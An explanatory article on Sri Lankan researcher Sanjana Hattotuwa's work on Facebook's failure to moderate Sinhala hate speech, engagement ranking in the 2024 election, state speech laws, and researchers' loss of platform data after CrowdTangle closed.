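# Sanjana Hattotuwa on platform governance and Big Tech accountability

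## Hate speech in Sinhala and Facebook's failure to moderate it, 2012–2020

Sanjana Hattotuwa is a Sri Lankan researcher who studies hate speech, propaganda and disinformation on social media. Much of his work concerns platform governance, which covers the rules on what people may post on services such as Facebook, how companies apply them, and how others can hold the companies to account. He argues that Meta (Facebook's parent company), X and TikTok moderate posts in smaller languages badly, profit from posts that stir up strong emotion, and have closed off the data outsiders need to check on them. He also distrusts governments that cite these failings to justify censorship.

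Hattotuwa founded Groundviews, Sri Lanka's first civic media website, in 2006 and ran it until June 2020, according to his profile at GlobalDev. He was also a senior researcher at the Centre for Policy Alternatives, the Sri Lankan think tank that published his first studies of Facebook. In 2021 he completed a doctorate at the University of Otago in New Zealand, with a thesis on Facebook and Twitter during four major political events in Sri Lanka in 2018 and 2019. He directed research at The Disinformation Project, a New Zealand group, from July 2021 to October 2024. He is a special advisor to the ICT4Peace Foundation in Switzerland.

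### A small country on a large platform

Sri Lanka has about 21 million people, roughly 70 per cent of them Sinhalese Buddhists. Their language, Sinhala, has almost no speakers elsewhere. The minorities include Tamil-speaking Hindus and Muslims. The Los Angeles Times reported in March 2018 that Muslims make up about 10 per cent of the population. After a long civil war between the state and Tamil rebels ended in 2009, hardline Buddhist groups made Muslims their new enemy, accusing them of plotting to outbreed and eventually rule the Sinhalese. The best known of these groups, Bodu Bala Sena ("Buddhist Power Force"), was founded by monks who had left a nationalist party because they thought it too mild. Anti-Muslim rallies and online campaigns grew from 2012 onwards.

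By 2018 about six million Sri Lankans used Facebook, many of them as a main source of news, but they were a tiny share of the company's users. BuzzFeed News noted in its April 2018 investigation, *We Had To Stop Facebook*, that Justin Bieber had about 14 times as many Facebook followers as Sri Lanka had Facebook users.

### How a reported post gets lost

Content moderation is a platform's review, removal, labelling or demotion of users' posts, by people or software. On Facebook in these years, it usually began when a user reported a post. A reviewer in one of several cities around the world compared the post with the Community Standards, Facebook's published rules, and took it down or left it up. Facebook then told the user who had reported it what the decision was. Software could also flag a post before anyone reported it, though Facebook says it deployed such software for Sinhala in 2018.

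Moderation of hateful posts in Sinhala could fail at several stages. Users first had to find the reporting tools and understand the rules, which Hattotuwa told The Hindu in 2020 was hard enough in English and "close to impossible in Sinhala". The report then needed a reviewer who could read the post. In March 2018 Facebook had about 14,000 people checking posts in more than 40 languages, while the platform supported more than 100. Even a fluent reviewer could miss what a post implied. In February 2018 a video showed a woman cutting open a bra and finding small blobs of gel in the padding. It did not mention Muslims, but Sri Lankans who knew the rumour that Muslim shops were sterilising Sinhalese women understood it at once, and users shared it more than 17,000 times. Some slurs are as hard to catch. The Tamil word for "brother", for example, is an insult in Sinhala when the inflection changes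 slightly.

Software did worse, because Sinhala is a low-resource language, one with little digital text, few tools and few trained reviewers. Yudhanjaya Wijeratne, a researcher at the Asian think tank LIRNEasia, tested language models released by Facebook's own laboratory. The models had apparently been trained on Sinhala Wikipedia, which is written formally. On Facebook, people write as they talk, mix in English, and often spell Sinhala words in Latin letters. The models labelled some of this mixture Punjabi. *Better Moderation of Hate Speech on Social Media* (Jayasinha and de Mel, 2021), a brief from the Sri Lankan firm Verité Research, notes that platforms' software also struggles to detect local-language text laid over a picture or video, as in memes.

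In March 2018, Facebook also mistakenly suspended the account of the lawyer Jeevanee Kariyawasam when she complained on the platform that the company was not blocking people who incited violence. It restored her account within a day. Other Sri Lankans had given up on the ordinary reporting procedure and formed groups of hundreds to report the same posts together, believing that Facebook responded only to mass reports.

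### *Liking Violence*

Hattotuwa first wrote about the problem in early 2013, after looking at around four of the most active extremist groups on Facebook. He warned that people who published racist material in Sinhala escaped the usual checks. A fuller study, *Liking violence* (Samaratunge and Hattotuwa, 2014), followed in September 2014. Shilpa Samaratunge led the research, which examined 20 Facebook pages of extremist Buddhist groups and their sympathisers. Later press reports tend to call these pages "groups".

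They chose the pages by content, level of activity and number of likes, and read public posts and comments from two weeks before to two weeks after 10 August 2013, when a mob attacked a Muslim prayer centre in Grandpass, a district of Colombo. They added some material from June 2014, when riots in the southern town of Aluthgama killed four people. They saved whatever they judged to be hate speech that built anti-Muslim feeling, translated the first ten comments under each post, and compared this material with a framework by Susan Benesch, a scholar of human rights law. Benesch separates hate speech in general from "dangerous speech", which in its context has a fair chance of setting off or worsening violence by one group against another. She assesses this by the speaker's influence, the audience's fears, the words themselves, the social and historical setting, and how the speech is spread.

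The pages contained examples in every category. Monks lent the pages authority. Posts said that Tamils had India and Muslims had the Middle East while the Sinhalese had only Sri Lanka, described Islam as a cancer, and claimed that Muslims were gathering swords. The pages also carried abuse of politicians, police officers, women, gay people and Buddhist monks who preached tolerance. Nearly all of the abuse was in Sinhala, much of it in captioned images, and it was publicly visible although Facebook's rules forbade it. Page administrators deleted dissenting comments. When Facebook did close a page, its followers moved together to a replacement with a different name.

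A sample like this can show that such material existed, how it worked and that Facebook left it up. Because Samaratunge and Hattotuwa picked pages for being extreme and popular, it can't show how common hatred was among Sinhala speakers on Facebook generally, or what the posts caused. They write that "correlation however isn't, as yet, causation" and say they draw no direct link between the posts and the attacks. Their most suggestive evidence is a chart from a page outside the 20, where activity rose slightly on Thursday 12 June 2014 and then sharply by the Saturday, as the Aluthgama violence broke out. They take this as a reason for concern about incitement, but the chart would look much the same if people had come to the page because of the violence.

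They blamed Facebook less than a culture of impunity and a state that did not apply its incitement laws to Buddhist extremists. Most of their recommendations were for Sri Lankans: counter-speech, media literacy, an anti-hate pledge for politicians, and regular monitoring in Sinhala and Tamil to give early warning of trouble. By 2018 Hattotuwa was asking far more of Facebook.

### The warnings and the riots

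The Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, produced two more studies, the second of which was *Voting in Hate* (2016). Hattotuwa raised the findings with Facebook's representatives whenever he met them. In November 2017, a Facebook team came from New Delhi to ask his advice on how Sri Lankan politicians could make better use of the platform. He told them to hire more people who could moderate Sinhala. They promised to look into it but later stopped replying.

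In late February 2018 a rumour spread online that a Muslim restaurant in the eastern town of Ampara was putting sterilisation pills in its food. Attackers forced the owner to "confess" on video, and a mob attacked Muslim businesses and a mosque. A few days before that attack, several Muslim men in the central Kandy District had beaten a Sinhalese truck driver in a road-rage dispute, and he later died in hospital. On 5 March Amith Weerasinghe, an anti-Muslim campaigner with more than 150,000 Facebook followers, posted a video from the town of Digana urging Sinhalese in the area to "wake up". Mobs burned Muslim homes, shops and mosques that week. Facebook later reported two deaths, while the Los Angeles Times reported three. The government declared a state of emergency and blocked Facebook for a week.

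During the riots, one post in Sinhala called for the killing of all Muslims, including children. A user reported it, and six days later Facebook replied that it broke no rule. This case is stronger evidence for Hattotuwa's charge than anything in the 2014 study, because the post had been reported and its meaning was plain, so neither the volume of posts nor coded language can explain Facebook's decision. He made the same point to the Los Angeles Times about the 2014 posts, which would have been obnoxious in any language, and said the company "had zero capacity to monitor Sinhala". At the end of March 2018, nearly four years after his think tank had given Facebook the links and screenshots, 16 of the 20 pages were still online.

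Facebook did not publish how many Sinhala-speaking moderators it had. Officials and activists whom the company had briefed told BuzzFeed News that it had two, both outside Sri Lanka. Later accounts repeat the number, including the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Content Moderation Failures Fuel Islamophobia and Discrimination on Social Media* (2024). NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, attributes it to officials, so the later accounts probably rely on the same briefings and don't independently confirm it.

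On 10 April 2018, as Facebook's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg prepared to testify before the US Congress, thirteen Sri Lankan organisations sent him the Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Open letter to Facebook* (2018). They wanted the company to disclose how many moderators handled Sinhala, in which office or time zone they worked, and their gender. They also wanted a deadline for resolving reports, with a shorter one during violence. They asked about moderators' gender because in September 2017 they had reported a Sinhala poem suggesting that women who say no mean yes, and Facebook had replied two days later that it was acceptable. The signatories also objected to the closed-door talks Facebook had just held with the government, fearing that officials would draw the company into suppressing dissent.

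### What Facebook conceded

Facebook's Delhi office replied a day later and promised more Sinhala reviewers. The Centre for Policy Alternatives noted in *Facebook responds to open letter from Sri Lankan civil society* (2018) that this was the first official response it had received after many years of trying. In June, Facebook spokeswoman Amrit Ahuja told the news agency AFP that "we did make mistakes and we were slow". She would not say how many Sinhala speakers the company employed in Sri Lanka, according to the Sunday Times' *Facebook staff to learn to identify inflammatory content after Lankan riots*.

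Facebook also hired Article One, a consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights in Sri Lanka. The consultants interviewed 29 organisations and experts in August and September 2018 and sat in on focus groups that Facebook ran with 150 regular users. Article One's *Assessing the Human Rights Impact of the Facebook Platform in Sri Lanka* (2018) supports much of what Hattotuwa had been saying. Most of the civil society groups told the consultants that they had tried to raise misuse of the platform with Facebook, some as far back as 2009, and that the company hardly responded until the government blocked the platform. Article One found that Facebook had left up posts that broke its own rules and had carried out no formal human rights due diligence in the country, which under UN principles means assessing, preventing and tracking the harm a company's decisions may do. The consultants were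 cautious about the link to the riots, saying that rumours and hate speech on the platform "may have led" to violence.

The assessment gives the only firm staffing figure from these years: Facebook had built up to 57 content moderators for Sri Lanka between March and September 2018. That was about one for every 120,000 of the platform's 6.85 million monthly users there. If the moderators worked forty-hour weeks spread evenly around the clock, 13 or 14 would have been on duty at a time to cover both Sinhala and Tamil. Article One does not break the number down by language, but it did recommend that Facebook publish its moderator numbers by language, location and gender, which is very nearly what the open letter had demanded.

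Facebook released a summary of the assessment in May 2020, twenty months after the fieldwork, and apologised for "the very real human rights impacts that resulted", the South China Morning Post reported. Its formal reply, *Sri Lanka Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2020), lists the steps it had taken since the riots. The company had hired "dozens more" moderators to cover Sinhala and Tamil at all hours, along with policy staff for Sri Lanka. It had introduced software to detect hate speech in Sinhala, an appeals process, and a rule against false rumours that could lead to imminent physical harm. It had also begun paying outside fact-checkers to review posts from Sri Lanka. The reply gives no count of moderators by language and no error rate for the software, so outsiders could not judge how well either worked.

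Hattotuwa welcomed the apology but thought it overdue and incomplete. He told The Hindu that Facebook was apologising for the misuse of its platform, but not for its "inability and unwillingness" to respond to the users and researchers who had warned it. He also did not accept that the remaining gaps were technical, since the company could make its help and reporting tools easier to find in Sinhala whenever it chose.

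Later figures suggest the problem outlasted the reforms. The UN in Sri Lanka tracks whether platforms remove harmful posts reported to them. It found that Facebook, YouTube and TikTok together took down 54 per cent of gendered harmful speech in November 2024 and 41 per cent in December.

### Reviewers, software or reputation

Wijeratne doubts that hiring moderators could ever solve this. He argues that human review is "never going to be enough", since Facebook would need half its users to check the posts of the other half. In his view, software has to handle most posts and leave the exceptions to people, but the most basic materials for doing this in Sinhala were missing.

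Wijeratne's arithmetic is an argument against reviewing everything, but it has less force against Hattotuwa's main complaint, which concerns posts that users had already found and reported. A competent reader could have judged the call to kill all Muslims in seconds. The two men don't really disagree about scale, since Hattotuwa wrote in 2014 that the volume of material made it technically impossible to assess hateful posts in close to real time, even in English. Wijeratne's case is strongest for the many posts that nobody reports, or that need to come down within minutes during a riot. It is weaker for coded material such as the bra video, because software that can't tell Sinhala from Punjabi is a poor substitute for someone who knows the rumour.

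To supply the missing materials, LIRNEasia compiled some 29 million words in Sinhala, English and Tamil from 533 Sri Lankan Facebook pages and published them for anyone to use. It needed CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public posts, to do so. According to LIRNEasia's *Bird By Bird* (2020), the think tank asked for access in late 2018 and got it towards the end of 2019. Facebook could therefore have relieved part of the shortage of Sinhala data.

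Article One also found that most of the people it consulted, including human rights advocates, defended Facebook and thought it had significant value to the country if the company managed it properly. Facebook paid for the assessment, and its 29 interviews may not represent wider opinion. Still, activists, women and gay Sri Lankans had few other places to organise, and small businesses run from home had found customers there. Hattotuwa's own work also describes benefits. His 2014 study calls social media a necessary vent for dissent that the mainstream press could not print, and his doctoral research, according to ICT4Peace's summary, found peaceful resistance on the same platforms that carried the hate. He always demanded that Facebook enforce its existing rules.

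Jayasinha and de Mel see little hope that the companies will moderate hate speech voluntarily. They also think it dangerous to give the state that job, because Sri Lankan governments had used hate speech laws against their critics. Police arrested the author Shakthika Sathkumara, for example, over a short story that hinted at sexual abuse by a Buddhist monk. Jayasinha and de Mel propose instead that civil society organise to damage a platform's reputation worldwide whenever it fails locally. They reason that a small country has no market power over Facebook, but that the company's share price depends largely on goodwill, which bad press from Sri Lanka can hurt as much as bad press from anywhere else.

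Their main local evidence is that Facebook reformed after the international coverage of the 2018 riots. But the government blocked Facebook in the same weeks, so either the coverage or the block could have prompted the reform. Rohan Samarajiva, a former telecommunications regulator who now chairs LIRNEasia, said of the senior Facebook staff who flew to Colombo that March, "They were coming to get the ban lifted." A strategy that depends on foreign coverage may also have to wait for a riot to attract it, and Hattotuwa had already spent four years trying to get an answer from Facebook without one.

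## Algorithmic amplification, elections and state control, 2018–2024

Hattotuwa's early complaints concerned posts that broke Facebook's rules, but from late 2018 he also tracked posts that mostly complied with them. On 26 October that year Sri Lanka's president dismissed the prime minister and appointed another, and for 51 days two men claimed the office. Hattotuwa measured what people shared during the dispute. The business magazine LMD reported from his research that a single Facebook page recorded about 80,000 shares on at least two days, and that three broadcasting groups far outperformed the newspapers. The Daily Mirror (2018), a Colombo newspaper, noted his finding that engagement with posts linked to the dismissed prime minister's party had risen markedly, on a platform where gossip and the rival Rajapaksa family had long dominated. Much of this traffic was political news that better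 enforcement of Facebook's rules would not have affected. Hattotuwa began to focus on why some posts spread so much further than others.

### How ranking rewards emotion

When someone opens Facebook, software gathers posts from accounts the person follows and from others it expects to interest them. It estimates how likely the person is to react to each post, comment on it or share it, and combines these estimates into a score. Engagement ranking puts the posts with the highest scores at the top, rather than the newest. If the first people to see a post respond to it, the software is more likely to show it to others, and this extra reach is called algorithmic amplification. Angry posts benefit if people respond to them more than to sober reporting, even if nobody at the company prefers them. Meta sells advertising, so it earns more when people stay longer.

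Hattotuwa calls the technique of exploiting this "limbic engagement", after the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion. He explained it to the journalist Buddhika Samaraweera in February 2026, in *Elections and info disorders* (2026). In his account, a meme or short video sets off fear, outrage or group loyalty before the viewer has thought about it, and the viewer shares it. He doesn't offer a way to measure this effect, so the concept alone isn't evidence that a given post succeeded for this reason.

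### The 2024 presidential election

Sri Lanka elected a president on 21 September 2024. The leading candidates were the incumbent Ranil Wickremesinghe, the opposition leader Sajith Premadasa, and Anura Kumara Dissanayake of the left-wing National People's Power.

In the account Hattotuwa gave Samaraweera, campaigns paid cash to the administrators of Facebook pages that had already built an audience through gossip, jokes or entertainment, and had them post political material. Dozens of pages published the same thing within a short time, their followers reacted, and the ranking software showed the posts to more people. The posts were organic content, not advertising bought through the platform, so they never appeared in Meta's Ad Library, its public archive of advertisements. Regulators could not see what they had cost. Supporters running a nominally independent campaign for a candidate did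 not have to report their spending.

He had documented part of this while it was happening. For *The viral spread of propaganda on Facebook* (2024), he searched Meta's Content Library, a research tool, for identical Sinhala posts on accounts that seemed unconnected. One post supporting Premadasa appeared on 39 accounts. Another appeared on 40 accounts, listing sums that named people had supposedly made through corruption and telling readers to choose Dissanayake's party. Matching posts on that many accounts suggest coordination, although enthusiastic supporters also copy one another. His evidence about money is weaker. He estimated from his own dealings with page administrators that such promotions cost tens of millions of rupees or more, but he published no payment records.

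The EU Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2024) supports his claims about the pages. Its observers found that all the leading candidates inserted messages into popular non-partisan entertainment groups, and that networks of linked pages mocked rivals or distorted their statements. The observers had only the Ad Library as a source on spending, so they could neither confirm nor rule out the cash payments.

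Hattotuwa argues that campaigns no longer need to lie, which leaves fact-checkers with nothing to correct. One post he collected quotes a foreign woman as saying that Wickremesinghe had saved Sri Lanka from sinking like a ship, and adds that people with any gratitude would elect him. A fact-checker could ask whether the woman existed, but the post would be nearly as persuasive if she didn't. The EU observers' figures are consistent with his claim. From mid-August they assessed 13,331 posts, 7,483 of them about the election, and identified outright falsehood in 13 and manipulated material in 53.

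His own collection, though, contains much that a fact-checker could correct. One post cited a survey giving Wickremesinghe 7.05 million votes, but he received 2.3 million, according to the Election Commission of Sri Lanka's *Presidential Election* (2024). Fabricated postal-vote results also circulated as professional-looking infographics. Fact-checkers corrected them, but Hattotuwa says the correction reached far fewer people than the original. The problem in such cases is speed and reach, so a faster correction or a label on every copy might still help.

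He contrasts this sharply with the 2019 presidential election, when he says researchers could more easily follow the proxy pages, mock polls and misleading advice to voters. The EU Election Observation Mission said in its *Preliminary Statement* (2019) that coordinated false or demeaning material "dwarfed credible news threads". Manjula Gajanayake, who heads the election-monitoring group IRES, told The Morning, a Colombo newspaper, that hate speech was minimal in 2024 by comparison, but organised disinformation was not.

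But fake news was also a minority of the 2019 campaign posts that Kaluarachchi and colleagues studied in public Facebook groups. Their study, which The Morning also reported, classed 9 per cent of posts as fake news, 17 per cent as causing social fragmentation and 26 per cent as promoting candidates. Democracy Reporting International (2020) analysed 3,362 Facebook posts from that campaign and was already examining the link between gossip sites and false information. Hattotuwa wrote in September 2024 that he was seeing the same coordination and hidden funding as in 2019 and 2020. The methods seem to have changed less than his 2026 account implies. Ethnic hatred had receded, and researchers could see less of what remained because Meta had closed its tracking tool CrowdTangle five weeks before the 2024 vote.

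### Dissanayake's victory

Dissanayake won 42.31 per cent of the vote on the first count, against 32.76 for Premadasa and 17.27 for Wickremesinghe. This is not the result one would expect if paid manipulation decided elections. In *Sri Lanka Elections*, the columnist Uditha Devapriya cited a tally, made during the campaign, showing that Wickremesinghe and Premadasa had each spent about 32 million rupees on Meta advertising and Dissanayake 7.1 million. The EU observers found that hostile pages targeted Dissanayake more often than any other candidate. They also heard concerns about coordinated propaganda on election day, most of it promoting Wickremesinghe.

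Hattotuwa accepts that popularity can beat money. He told Samaraweera that Dissanayake's campaign drew five times as many Facebook shares as the other two combined. He gave no source for the figure, and his articles from September 2024 don't count shares by candidate. The EU mission published a count of comments, in which Wickremesinghe led with 984 per post, three times as many as either rival. Both findings can be true, since people comment on posts by politicians they dislike and share posts by those they support.

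Even if the fivefold figure is right, it doesn't show that the support was spontaneous. Hattotuwa wrote in a 2024 article that hidden money and coordinated posting applied to all the leading candidates, including Dissanayake, so some of the shares could have come from the same kind of network as his opponents'. But voters also had their own reasons to want a change. For *Digital partisans* (2024), Hattotuwa read 4,280 comments under nine popular posts on the candidates' official pages and found many people describing Dissanayake as an honest alternative to parties they blamed for corruption. Comments on a candidate's own page come largely from fans, so they are better evidence of why people supported him than of how many did.

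He also said, again without naming a source, that 70 per cent of users who engaged with election content read only the headlines before sharing. The nearest published match is *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), which analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links and found that about 75 per cent of shared links had not been clicked first. That figure measures links rather than users, and the posts date from 2017 to 2020. The finding also has little bearing on memes and infographics, which have no article behind them to read.

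### What experiments with feeds have found

The charge that platforms accelerate manipulation rests on the claims that ranking gives emotive posts extra reach and that this extra reach changes what people feel or do. Researchers have tested both claims by altering the feeds of randomly chosen users.

In the experiment closest to Sri Lankan conditions, described in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), some users in India received randomly selected posts instead of a personalised feed for a month. Among users who had previously seen the most toxic content, those with the normal feed saw 38 toxic posts and those with the random feed saw about 19, or 49 per cent fewer. Among users who had previously seen the least, those with the normal feed saw 10 and those with the random feed saw about 13. Personalised ranking therefore showed more toxic posts to people who already had a taste for them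 and somewhat fewer to everyone else. Users with the random feed spent 35 per cent less time online, which fits Hattotuwa's argument about profit. Their sharing of toxic posts fell by less than their exposure did, because they shared a larger proportion of the ones they saw.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested how the ranking of posts affects users' feelings. The study, which *Science* published in November 2025, followed 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility towards opponents or democracy and marked those with at least four. Participants saw their usual feeds for three days. For the next week, some had marked posts moved far down their feeds, others had extra marked posts inserted,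 and control groups kept their original feeds.

On a scale from 0 to 100, warmth towards the other party rose by 2.11 points when participants saw fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.48 when they saw more. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in American attitudes. Anger, which participants rated while scrolling, moved by about five points in each direction, but the difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. The results support the idea that hostile posts affect people. They give less support to the idea that hostility increases engagement, since neither change significantly affected sharing or time spent on X. Hostile political posts also drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts as a whole drew more than posts on other subjects.

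Other results are mixed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises a seven-week experiment on X in which moving people from a chronological feed to the ranked one raised their engagement and shifted their opinions in a conservative direction. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect, partly because users of the ranked feed had begun following conservative activists and kept following them afterwards. Neither switch changed hostility between parties. Piccardi and colleagues note that experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election also found no evidence that a chronological feed altered polarisation. Changing what the ranking algorithm rewards may work better than switching it off. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking systems on Facebook, X and Reddit,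 which, according to its subtitle, reduced polarisation without a loss of engagement.

These studies make it plausible that ranking influenced what Sri Lankans saw and, slightly, how they felt, but they don't show by how much. Americans rating the opposing party in a two-party system are a poor stand-in for Sinhala speakers choosing among three candidates, and none of the studies measured votes or violence. The experiments could also underestimate the effect because they change only some people's feeds. If page administrators write angrier posts because ranking promotes them, those posts keep circulating during the experiment.

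Hattotuwa makes stronger claims than this evidence supports. In *Social Media, Democracy, and Violence in South Asia* (2025), he calls the platforms "industrial engines" of violence and says amplification turns disinformation into mass atrocities. Yet the same note rejects what he calls a Western view of social media as the root cause and describes platforms as deepening existing divisions, a description that fits the experiments much better.

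### Blocks, speech laws and protest

Sri Lankan governments have responded to online hatred by blocking platforms and prosecuting speakers. During the March 2018 riots, the government blocked Facebook, WhatsApp, Twitter and Instagram, but many people got round the block with virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. The block lasted 72 hours according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, or a week according to other accounts. The government blocked platforms again in April 2019, after the Easter Sunday bombings of churches and hotels killed more than 250 people, but mobs still attacked Muslims. A month after the bombings, people in the town of Chilaw misread a Muslim businessman's Facebook comment as a threat, and further attacks followed.

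Hattotuwa told Deeksha Udupa, in *How Sri Lanka's Laws Are Enabling Hate Speech and Disinformation*, that the 2019 block made things worse because it cut off people who were trying to calm the situation, including those spreading news of Sinhalese families who had opened their homes to Muslims. He had found no evidence that such blocks lastingly reduce violence. That lack of evidence is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to impose a block, but it doesn't prove that the 2019 block made things worse, because nobody knows how much violence there would have been without it.

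Hattotuwa objects to speech laws because of how governments have used them. The ICCPR Act of 2007, named after the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, bans advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination or violence. He considers its text rather progressive, but says the authorities have spent more than 17 years using it to jail poets, authors and activists while people who promoted hatred went free.

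He also objects to the text of the Online Safety Act of 2024. The Act, which the government presented as protection for women and children, gives a commission power to act against statements it considers prohibited and applies to people outside Sri Lanka. Hattotuwa told Udupa that it was among the worst laws any Sri Lankan parliament had passed since independence in 1948. He feared most for Tamils in Sri Lanka, who live under heavy surveillance and had used social media to discuss war crimes, and for Tamils abroad. The Act outlasted the government that introduced it. In September 2025, a year after Dissanayake took office, Hattotuwa still described it as an unprecedented threat to democracy that drew attention away from the real problem of online incitement.

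His deeper reason for distrusting such laws is that people use the same platforms for hatred and democratic protest. In 2022, as the economy collapsed, mass protests known as the aragalaya ("struggle") drove Sri Lanka's President Gotabaya Rajapaksa from power. Newspapers had run out of newsprint and power cuts kept televisions off, so political argument moved to social media and largely stayed there. Protesters' posts were angry and spread fast, much like the posts Hattotuwa worries about at elections. A law or ranking change aimed at inflammatory content could easily have suppressed the protesters' posts. The two uses also overlap. By 2024, he says, campaigns had taken over some of the pages and networks that grew out of the protests.

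### Exposing money and coordination

Hattotuwa would instead leave political speech alone and expose who pays for and coordinates it. He wants the Election Commission to have a unit of analysts who can track networks of pages and their spending in real time. He would have campaign-finance law count payments for organic posts as spending and cover people who campaign independently for a candidate. He also wants a formal agreement with Meta during elections that extends the company's transparency rules to coordinated organic posts. The unit might publish research like his own *How a travel ban on Gotabaya Rajapaksa re-engineered the online defence*, from June 2026. It examined how a court order was related to a surge of Facebook posts about a former intelligence chief, and did not require anyone to take a post down.

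The plan gives a large job to the Election Commission, which Hattotuwa doesn't trust. He told Udupa in 2024 that the commission had "zero capacity" to understand the issue and was itself part of the problem. That year it issued social media guidelines, which page administrators ignored, and asked platforms to remove 793 posts. The EU observers reported that by the day before the vote, the companies had rejected 116 requests and not yet decided 556, so at most 121 had succeeded. One of the models Hattotuwa recommends, Mexico's memorandum with Facebook, is also an arrangement for flagging content, and a similar agreement could bring back the official judgement of speech that he wants to avoid.

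The wider state is no more neutral. EU observers reported that during the 2024 campaign, President Wickremesinghe's official website sent visitors to his campaign accounts, and his media division paid for Facebook advertisements praising his record. The legal scholar Gehan Gunatilleke (2021) argues that Sri Lankans can't understand disinformation in their country without looking at what the state produces and at the private media that go along with it. A government that controlled the monitoring unit could use it against opponents. Protest movements also post the same message on many pages at once, so in 2022 the government could have used a map of coordinated accounts to identify and arrest organisers.

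Requiring proof of payment before naming anyone would reduce that danger, but page data doesn't show payments. Investigators would need financial records or administrators willing to talk, and therefore legal powers under independent supervision. Hattotuwa also wants journalists and civil society groups to trace the networks themselves. They have more reason than the state to expose an incumbent, but they can only trace networks that the platforms let them see.

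## Closed data and the end of fact-checking, 2024–2026

Hattotuwa wants journalists and civil society groups to trace networks of pages, which requires data on what those pages post and how far it spreads. They could get much of this data from CrowdTangle until Meta closed the tool on 14 August 2024. A researcher in Colombo could search it for a Sinhala phrase, see which pages had used the phrase, compare their reactions and shares over time, and download the results. A browser plug-in listed the accounts that had shared a particular link.

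Meta had neglected CrowdTangle for years. According to Social Media Lab's *A First Look at Meta's New Content Library and Content Library API* (2024), the company broke up the team behind the tool in 2021 and stopped admitting new users.

### What replaced CrowdTangle

The replacement, the Meta Content Library, also covers public posts, but far fewer people can use it. Applicants must belong to a university or a non-profit whose main purpose is research, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (2024). Tens of thousands of people had used CrowdTangle, while Meta had reportedly admitted only "several hundred" researchers to the new library when Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an 'invaluable' research tool* appeared. Library users also could not export data or analyse it with outside software, and they saw fewer posts from public figures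 with small followings, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024). The last limit matters in a small country, where a page can be influential with an audience that is tiny by Meta's standards.

Hattotuwa called the library "risibly poor" in *The viral spread of propaganda on Facebook*, and told Samaraweera that CrowdTangle's closure left independent researchers "almost entirely blind" to coordinated pages. Yet he had used the library weeks after the closure to trace identical election posts. The closure did more harm to people who could not get access to the library, such as reporters at commercial newspapers, and to projects that need bulk downloads, such as LIRNEasia's collection of Sinhala text.

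Meta said in its defence that CrowdTangle did not give a full picture of activity on its platforms, according to BTW Media's *Meta ignores requests from researchers to shut down CrowdTangle*. This was partly right, because CrowdTangle counted reactions, comments and shares but not views, so a post that a small group argued over could look more popular than it was. That is a reason to add view counts, but it doesn't explain why Meta shut out most journalists or restricted downloads.

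Other platforms also became harder to study. Hattotuwa told Udupa in October 2024 that Elon Musk had left researchers with "zero insight" into X. He also said that TikTok "seems to be struggling", but gave no details.

That leaves research that the companies fund and supply with data. Hattotuwa objects that academics who do it sign non-disclosure agreements and receive data nobody else may see, so other researchers have to take their findings on trust. The findings may still be right, but the agreements make mistakes harder to catch and let the company decide which countries are worth studying. Some studies don't need the company's help. Piccardi's team, for example, reordered X feeds with a browser extension. This works for volunteers' own feeds, but it can't show which pages in Sri Lanka are posting the same thing.

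### Europe's data rules

Hattotuwa told Udupa that the pressure to open up might come from the EU's Digital Services Act, although he did not call it a desirable model. The Act puts its strictest duties on services that at least 10 per cent of the EU's population use each month. These duties include assessing "systemic risks in the Union", such as harm to elections, and giving researchers access to data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Fines can reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Since 29 October 2025, officially vetted researchers have also been able to request non-public data.

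Enforcement has gone furthest against X. The European Commission fined it €120 million in December 2025, partly over researchers' access to public data (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). X then promised to give eligible researchers free access, screen them faster and drop the contract terms that stopped them from collecting public posts automatically. The Commission accepted this plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out. In *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), it acknowledges that the EU's Board for Digital Services had judged the plan insufficient.

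The Commission has moved more slowly against the other two companies. In October 2025 it accused both of failing to give researchers adequate access, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. Meta made legally binding commitments on 30 November 2026, but *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA* describes only changes to how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. A further preliminary finding against TikTok concerns its recommendation software.

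The Act probably does little for anyone studying Sri Lanka. It concerns risks in the EU, so a project on Sinhala pages read only in Sri Lanka would be unlikely to qualify. A team might have a better chance if it studied effects on Sri Lankans living in Europe, or worked with a European university on a question that covers both places. A Sri Lankan election monitor who wants to know what is spreading online in Kandy still depends on what Meta chooses to offer.

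### Meta's January 2025 decision

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States. Under this programme, Meta pays outside organisations to rate posts, labels those they find false or altered, and may show them to fewer people. Opinions and politicians' own statements are exempt. Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, a system that began at X, in which users write and rate notes that add context to posts. Users can add notes to opinions and politicians' posts, but a note doesn't reduce a post's reach. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful conduct in the US and elsewhere.

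Hattotuwa replied the next day in *Meta's Dangerous New Direction Will Enable Atrocity by Design*, an article for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate. He predicted that people would die as a result. He argued that professional fact-checkers follow set methods, whereas a crowd may prefer what is popular to what is accurate, and a government can send its supporters to join the crowd. He also wrote, wrongly, that Meta had decided to "completely dismantle" its fact-checking programme. Meta ended it only in the US and renewed contracts elsewhere for 2026, though with less money. The countries he feared for have therefore not yet undergone the change he described.

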